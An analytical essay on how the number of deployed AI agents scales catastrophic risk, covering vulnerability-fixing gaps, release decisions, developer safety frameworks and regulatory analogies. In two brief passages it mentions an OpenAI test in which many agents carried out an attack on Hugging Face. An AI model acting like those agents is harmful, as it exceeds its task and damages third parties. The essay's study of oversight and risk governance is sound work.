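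Defence wins at high effort in these models because a defender who fully covers one point stops the attack there, and can eventually cover every point. Outside these models, it doesn't always win. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, since interceptors fired in great numbers would get in each other's way. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping a missile and the defender fires two at each missile. Adding weapons on both sides then helps only the attacker, because a quarter of the missiles get through on average, so two hit the ship if the attacker fires eight and 20 hit it if the attacker fires 80.

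### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The software model treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, but someone still has to fix it. The largest test of this so far is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

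Companies that own the code can fix it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. A few months earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported 22 flaws found in two weeks of searching with an older Claude model.

Fixes have come much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to these projects. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

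| Open-source flaws found by Claude | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Still open | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. That is better than in the spring, when the security company Tuskira counted 25 reports and 1.5 fixes a day, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). The number of open flaws still tripled. The reports also cover only a small part of what the models flagged. By November they had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside experts had reviewed 6,376 of them.

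The figures have problems. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many of the reports were too recent for anyone to have acted on them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixes when its summary gave the number as 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) also criticised the company for releasing too little detail for others to check its claims.

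Slow fixing can reverse the result of the software model. Suppose defenders fix only a fraction φ of the flaws they find. If p is each side's chance of finding a given flaw, the share that attackers can use is

p(1 − φp).

| Effort on each side (s) | All found flaws fixed | Half fixed | 12% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.69 | 25% | 37% | 47% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% | 84% |

If defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find, this share keeps rising as both sides search harder, so more effort never starts to help defenders. The 12% in the last column matches the November count but is probably too pessimistic for software in general. For example, businesses used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

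The main constraint is people, who have to check that a flaw is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Agents that did this checking and wrote reliable fixes would contribute more to defence than agents that only found more flaws.

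Fixing flaws faster also has drawbacks. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the year's count of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. That month, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggests that hurried patches were breaking things.

*AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the share of flaws needing urgent action has stayed steady. Finding ten times as many flaws therefore doesn't make attacks ten times as likely.

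But attackers are getting faster. Joos reports that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. Tuskira estimates that a fix reaches businesses three to five months after the flaw is privately reported to the maintainer. The two periods start at different points, so they don't show that the typical attack comes before the typical fix, but the margin is small. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* notes that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each.

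Before Glasswing, CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, judged that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. It gave three reasons why this might change. First, attackers can concentrate expensive models on one target, while defenders have to cover everything. If one thorough search costs $10,000, an attacker can spend that on just one of a company's 1,000 programs, but the company needs $10 million to search them all. Second, AI could carry out an entire attack at machine speed. Third, an unreliable agent is a bigger problem for a hospital defending its network than for a criminal who doesn't mind collateral damage.

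In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for an advantage on each side. For example, attackers need to succeed only once, but defenders outnumber them. Lohn concluded that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, says in a summary that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if it does their work reliably and they can keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Judging by the open-source figures, defenders don't seem to have been keeping up in 2026.

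### When there is nothing to patch

Once an engineered pathogen is spreading, defenders have to make tests, treatments and vaccines and get them to people, which takes longer than sending out a software update. AI may speed up vaccine design, but design is often the quick part. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. Regulators first authorised the vaccine that December, after trials that AI agents could not simply have skipped.

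A single successful release could also be enough to cause a pandemic, because a pathogen spreads by itself. People can't undo a pandemic the way a company can often recover from a break-in. Suppose there are 100 attempts to release a pathogen and defences stop 99% of them. The chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. If AI then multiplies the attempts by ten and makes defences ten times less likely to fail, the chance is still about 63%.

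Defence is easier before a pathogen is released. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and AI agents could help them check every order. Every supplier would have to take part, since an attacker would go to whichever one did not. Air filters and protective masks would help against many pathogens, including ones nobody has identified, but factories would have to produce them in advance.

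Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, so their result for software shouldn't be applied to pathogens. The Course Correct, a blog critical of the idea that defensive technology is enough, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". Amodei thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence.

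The blog itself argues that there is no single balance, because an improvement against one attacker can make another more dangerous. In its example, a country has a highly contagious bioweapon but has never used it against its neighbour, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The neighbour then builds an impenetrable wall against invasion, which removes that fear. A state that could secretly vaccinate its own people would have a similar advantage, even though vaccines are among the most defensive technologies.

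### The historical record

History gives some reason to doubt that AI will change the balance between attack and defense much. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and criminals can now carry more of it than large companies once owned, but cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet. The share of people who die in wars shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, despite the change from swords to aircraft. Sequencing a human genome has become roughly a million times cheaper with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. One explanation is that attackers also have to defend, as invaders do when they hold the land they take and hackers do when they protect their own systems.

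These measures may not track the balance between attack and defence, though. War deaths depend largely on how many losses a country will accept before it gives up. Online crime can look stable because people only put valuable things on the internet once they can protect them. Encryption suggests that the balance can change a great deal. In the Second World War, teams of experts could break major military codes, but today anyone can download encryption that no government is known to be able to break directly. That change favoured defenders, but a later one might favour attackers.

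A stable average is also not very reassuring if one large swing could be fatal. Yearly war deaths have ranged from about 1 to 100 per 100,000 people, and a pandemic that deviated as far from its usual toll could kill a large part of humanity before defences caught up. The explanation that attackers must also defend themselves doesn't apply to someone willing to die in the attack.

### Growth and the length of the dangerous period

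Added agents may lower risk over a century even if they raise it this year, because they could bring technology that makes the world safer sooner. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a general version of this argument about economic growth. It considers only existential risk, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss.

In their first model, the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. If δ(T) is the danger at technology level T and v is the speed at which society passes through that level, the cumulative risk is

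∫ δ(T)/v dT,

and the probability of never having an existential catastrophe is e raised to minus this amount. Moving twice as fast halves the time at each level, and so halves the cumulative risk.

Suppose that a society faces 50 years at a risk of 0.1% a year, then 50 years at 1%, and is safe after that (the numbers are invented). A society that develops twice as fast spends 25 years in each stage. After 50 years, the faster society has had a 24% chance of catastrophe and the slower one 5%, so speed would look like a mistake. After 100 years, the faster society's chance is still 24%, but the slower one's has risen to 42%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this trade-off as larger yearly risks for fewer years.

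This argument would support adding agents if their only effect were to shorten the dangerous period, but they also add risk. In the worked example, 10,000 agents doubled the yearly risk, so they would have to shorten that period by more than half to lower the cumulative risk.

The argument also depends on the danger eventually falling towards zero. If it never does, an existential catastrophe is certain however fast growth is. This reasoning is less reassuring for catastrophes that humanity could survive, since they could happen repeatedly and faster growth could make them more frequent.

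Safety measures also have to keep pace with dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of survival falls to zero. This imbalance is a serious problem with AI agents, which are already finding flaws faster than people fix them. Agents might also speed up the design of pathogens much more than the testing of vaccines.

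The second part of the paper explains why the danger might fall. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they are willing to pay more for safety. In the model, society consumes a fraction x of what its technology allows, and the danger is proportional to

T^α x^β,

where β is greater than both α and 1. If α is 1 and β is 2, a society with ten times the technology could keep its consumption constant by setting x to a tenth, and its yearly danger would also fall to a tenth. Risk could therefore rise at first, while people are poor and eager to grow, and later decline. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve.

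This works only if people recognise the danger and act together. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could prevent the decline, and that society might underestimate the risk if an AI's values become fixed before anyone recognises it. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered.

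Some risks also come from developing a technology rather than living with it. If each new experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the cumulative risk unchanged, but doing many at once could raise it. If running twice as many experiments a year makes each year four times as dangerous, finishing them in half the time doubles the cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025 revision) accepts this possibility in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The revision concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, which still allows for growth that is too fast. Thousands of AI agents running experiments in parallel, with little time for people to check each result, could push growth past the lowest-risk rate.

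## How release decisions count the risk

A developer largely chooses how many agents there are. After training a model, it can keep the model for its own staff, sell it to a few vetted customers, include it in a cheap subscription or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can run copies. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe. A thousand copies in the developer's offices would carry a yearly risk of one in a million, while 100 million copies in a subscription would carry a yearly risk of about 10%.

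### The dangerous valley

Safety work can raise total risk if it leads a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley. If a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer holds it back, because it would lose more from a catastrophe than it would earn from the release. If the system is very safe, the developer releases it and it does little harm. In between, the system is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to gain.

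The valley exists because the developer bears only part of the harm. Suppose a release puts N agents to work, each with a rate of p. It earns the developer π a year and is worth B a year to society, including the developer. A catastrophe costs society D but costs the developer only L, since a company can't lose more than it owns. The developer gains from the release if NpL is below π, and society gains if NpD is below B. The valley therefore contains every rate in the range

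B/(ND) < p < π/(NL).

All the numbers in the table are invented. A release consists of 100 million agents, which earn the developer $10 billion a year and are worth $100 billion a year to society. A catastrophe costs society $100 trillion and the developer $100 billion.

| Rate per agent per year | Agents released | Expected catastrophes per year | Developer's expected gain per year | Society's expected gain per year |
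|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 2 billion | 100 million | 0.05 | $5 billion | −$4,900 billion |
| 1 in 20 billion | 100 million | 0.005 | $9.5 billion | −$400 billion |
| 1 in 200 billion | 100 million | 0.0005 | $9.95 billion | $50 billion |

At a catastrophe rate of 1 in 100 million, the developer would expect to lose $90 billion a year by releasing agents, so it releases none. If engineers then make the agent 20 times safer, the developer releases it, and society goes from expecting no catastrophes to expecting one every 20 years. The agent would have to become another 50 times safer for society to break even.

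This developer knows the exact risk, but Guest and colleagues point out that a developer can also enter the valley by overestimating how safe its system is. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake grows with the number of developers. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging such a system safe enough, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them releases it.

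Guest and colleagues don't conclude that safety work is a bad idea, since an agent that keeps getting safer eventually leaves the valley. They suggest licences, which would let a government block a release the developer wants. They also suggest a "windfall clause", under which developers give away profits above some very high level. That would lower π, but halving the developer's profit in the example would only narrow the valley from a 100-fold range of rates to a 50-fold one. Restricting access to large computing clusters would leave fewer developers able to decide on a release alone, though Guest and colleagues acknowledge that it could also concentrate power.

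Real developers sometimes hold back a profitable model. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. As of 30 November 2026, Anthropic had recently paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Perhaps these companies give some weight to society's losses, or expect a serious incident to cost them a great deal. Either would narrow the valley, but competition could widen it again.

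### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds to what already exists, including other developers' models. It can be negative. Suppose a new model's agents are half as dangerous as a rival model's, and 90% of them replace the rival's agents. The break-even condition for humans and AI agents applies here too, with the rival's agents in place of the humans. The release lowers total risk because the displacement share, 0.9, is greater than the relative rate, 0.5. If only 30% of the new agents replaced the rival's, the release would raise total risk.

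Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose every release raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 5%, and each developer compares its model only with those already on the market. Each could truthfully say that its release made little difference, but after 20 releases the risk would be 2.65 times as high as it was originally. If the developers had instead measured the increase from the original risk and agreed to keep it within 50%, they would have rejected the ninth release.

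Two developers can also each use the other's release to justify their own. Suppose both have a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and an attacker needs only one of the models. If one developer releases its model, the other adds no risk by releasing its own. Each can then claim a marginal risk of zero if the other releases, although together they have created all of the risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A rival's release does not pose risks "unavoidably" if the rival would hold back when Anthropic did.

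Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It changed this commitment because it feared that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This argument is weaker if many users would go without a capable agent during a pause instead of switching to a more dangerous model. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the revised policy requires it to compare its models with competitors' capabilities and safeguards, but not to estimate how many users would switch.

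Anthropic has put some limits on the argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company has also promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match them or wait. That would solve the problem of the two developers who excuse each other, but Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold and expects it often won't have enough information to tell.

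*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about these constraints than to leave in place promises it won't follow. It also warns that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What developers' frameworks judge

Anthropic's framework comes closest to assessing total risk. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report that covers all its public models and some internal ones and includes an overall assessment. Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk "across all our deployed models". But the reports don't have to include the number of running copies or users. Each report also covers only one company's models, so several companies could each report an acceptable risk while their combined risk was unacceptable.

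Some of Anthropic's reasoning takes scale into account. Its threshold for dangerous misalignment applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a model could cross it through wider use alone. In 2025, the company decided that its security standard for models that could help make weapons did not have to cover some kinds of malicious insiders. It explained that the danger came from many users getting an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one made little difference.

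Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons avoids the problem of accumulating releases. A model meets the threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. The policy's example of "otherwise" is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023, so a later model doesn't fall below the threshold just because it is only slightly more helpful than its predecessor.

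OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates individual models by capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. Both levels describe what a model can do, so a model stays at the same level whether a thousand copies are running or a billion.

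OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk doesn't increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This condition does refer to total risk, but whether OpenAI meets it depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes the competitor's model, OpenAI could meet the condition even if the two releases together raised the total.

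The framework was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, when the company published a separate document on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the company described safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and then to public use. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, which again leaves out the number of copies.

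The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also compares individual models with a list of dangerous capability levels. In an earlier version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, relied most heavily on comparing a model with what already existed. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios and the company couldn't reduce the danger. Under such a test, once one model has made an attack possible, a second may not count as uniquely enabling it, even if it gives the same ability to a hundred million more people.

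### Limits on rates, numbers, users and capabilities

Most safety measures, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or monitoring what it does, lower the rate per agent. With N agents, total risk stays below a limit T only if that rate stays below T/N, so the permitted rate falls as the number of agents grows. According to Epoch AI's figures, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the number of agents grew as fast, their average rate would have to fall by 78% in that year to keep their combined risk constant.

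Safety measures meant to lower the risk per agent can also reduce the number of agents in use. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. If that raised the price of an agent by 20% and the elasticity of demand were 1, people would use it about 17% less, the reverse of the rebound effect.

Direct limits on the number of agents are rare. Anthropic's policy comes close by requiring the company's risk reports to cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research, but it doesn't cap the number of agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a limit on customers would have made no difference because none of the agents had an outside user. A government could limit the number of agents by restricting the supply of computing power, but this would also restrict harmless agents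 and those that defend against attacks. Capping agents directly would require a reliable way to count sub-agents.

The European Union's AI Act considers how many users a model has but doesn't limit that number. The law places extra duties, such as testing and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these concern size and capability, but two concern reach. These two are the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU market, which the law presumes is high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

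A model's reach can therefore bring it under stricter rules even if its capabilities stay the same. But the criteria apply to each model separately. Ten similar models with 9,000 business users each would fall below the threshold for the presumption, although together they might reach 90,000 businesses. Each business also counts once, whether it runs one agent or 10,000.

OpenAI has limited the number of users directly. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned a broad release but would let only a small group of testers use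 the model's full cyber capabilities.

For everyone else, OpenAI made Astra harder to use for harmful cyber requests and monitored its activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* quotes Amelia Glaese, who oversees the company's safety work, as saying these measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

Limiting a model to a small group of users can greatly reduce misuse, because the group is unlikely to include one of the rare people who would use the model for mass destruction. If one person in ten million would do so, a group of 1,000 has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of including one, even before any vetting. But those 1,000 users could each run 1,000 agents. Limiting users therefore does much less to reduce the risk from agents that cause harm on their own, because that risk grows with the number of copies.

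A restricted release can also give defenders a head start. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find security flaws and work out how to exploit them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company's researchers had already used it to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

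But OpenAI planned to relax that limit within weeks and give access to all approved customers of its programme for authorised security work. On the day of the release, it also gave all of them access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. A safety assessment for the original small group wouldn't cover this larger one.

Rules about capability can keep a dangerous ability away from every user, which in Sotos's terms keeps E down. But a capability threshold applies equally to the first copy and the hundred-millionth. Developers also usually test one copy at a time, so they could miss what a large group can do together, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

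Anthropic's newest rule limits how quickly capability grows, but not how many copies of a model customers can run. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a new generation would otherwise take 180 days (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would add at most 8%, compared with 33% to 50% for the waits he recommended. The rule gives the company a little more time to study each model.

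### Smokers who quit and people who start

A 2009 American law already requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to judge a new tobacco product by its effect on the whole population. The company must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and the FDA must weigh the chance that existing users will quit against the chance that non-users will start. An e-cigarette could be much less harmful than a cigarette and still fail if it attracted enough people who would never have smoked. These people are the equivalent of AI's new users, for whom the right baseline is no product at all.

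Two studies published in 2018 reached opposite conclusions about e-cigarettes. *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use in the United States* (Samir Soneji and colleagues) estimated that Americans would lose about 1.5 million years of life because of e-cigarette use in 2014. *Potential deaths averted in USA by replacing cigarettes with e-cigarettes* (David Levy and colleagues) estimated that switching most smokers to e-cigarettes over ten years would save 86.7 million years of life in an optimistic scenario and 20.8 million in a pessimistic one.

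The two research teams largely agreed about how dangerous e-cigarettes are. Soneji and colleagues assumed in their main estimate that e-cigarettes are 95% less harmful than cigarettes, as Levy and colleagues did in their optimistic scenario. When Soneji and colleagues assumed 75% instead, the loss rose only slightly, to 1.55 million years.

The two e-cigarette studies disagreed about who would stop smoking and who would start. Soneji and colleagues estimated that e-cigarettes would help about 2,070 adults quit for good, with a range from 42,900 fewer quitters to 46,200 more. They also estimated that 168,000 young people who had never smoked would become daily smokers after trying e-cigarettes. Levy and colleagues instead assumed that e-cigarettes would largely replace cigarettes and calculated the effects. In the terms used for AI agents, both studies could use the same relative rate r and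 get opposite signs for the net effect because they differed about displacement and new users.

Later data fit poorly with a large rise in smoking. In the US government's National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who smoked cigarettes fell from about 8% in 2018 to under 2% in 2024. It might have fallen further without e-cigarettes, so the data don't settle whether e-cigarettes increased smoking, but surveys could at least track how many students smoked.

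The FDA has rejected many flavoured e-cigarette liquids because the manufacturers hadn't shown that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk of attracting young people. In 2025, the Supreme Court largely sided with the agency in a dispute over these rejections.

A regulator could similarly ask AI developers how many agents would replace a more dangerous source of risk and how many would be additions. But researchers can estimate the dangers of smoking from the hundreds of thousands of Americans it kills every year, and nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI agents. The harm from smoking also falls mostly on the smoker, whereas one AI user could harm millions of people who never chose the risk. And because deaths from smoking add up one by one, a regulator that misjudges a tobacco product can correct the mistake after a few years of bad results, while a single AI catastrophe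 might happen before there are any bad results to learn from.

### Safer flights and more of them

Aviation officials had to consider the growing number of flights as well as the safety of each one. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, President Clinton appointed the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security. The accident rate had changed little for about two decades, but traffic was growing. The commission's 1997 report cited a Boeing projection that unless the accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015.

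The commission therefore recommended that the United States cut its rate of fatal accidents to a fifth within ten years. If traffic doubled in that time, the number of fatal accidents would fall to 40% of its original level, whereas at an unchanged rate it would double. Because the target applied to the rate, the total could still have risen if traffic had grown more than five-fold, but nobody expected that. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group formed by government and industry, later reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights had fallen by 83% from 1998 to 2008.

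Applying the same method to AI agents would mean projecting how many will run and setting a rate low enough to keep the total acceptable. At the growth Epoch AI measured, a five-fold cut in the rate would offset only about one year's increase. Officials would also struggle to check whether developers had met the target. There were enough airline accidents to calculate a rate, and investigators could learn what had gone wrong from the wreckage. A clean record for AI agents would provide little evidence about an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per agent.

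Aviation regulators can also ground every copy of a faulty design. They did so with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Guest and colleagues recommend that developers run models on their own servers so that they can similarly restrict or withdraw them. A developer can't recall the copies of a model once it has published the weights.
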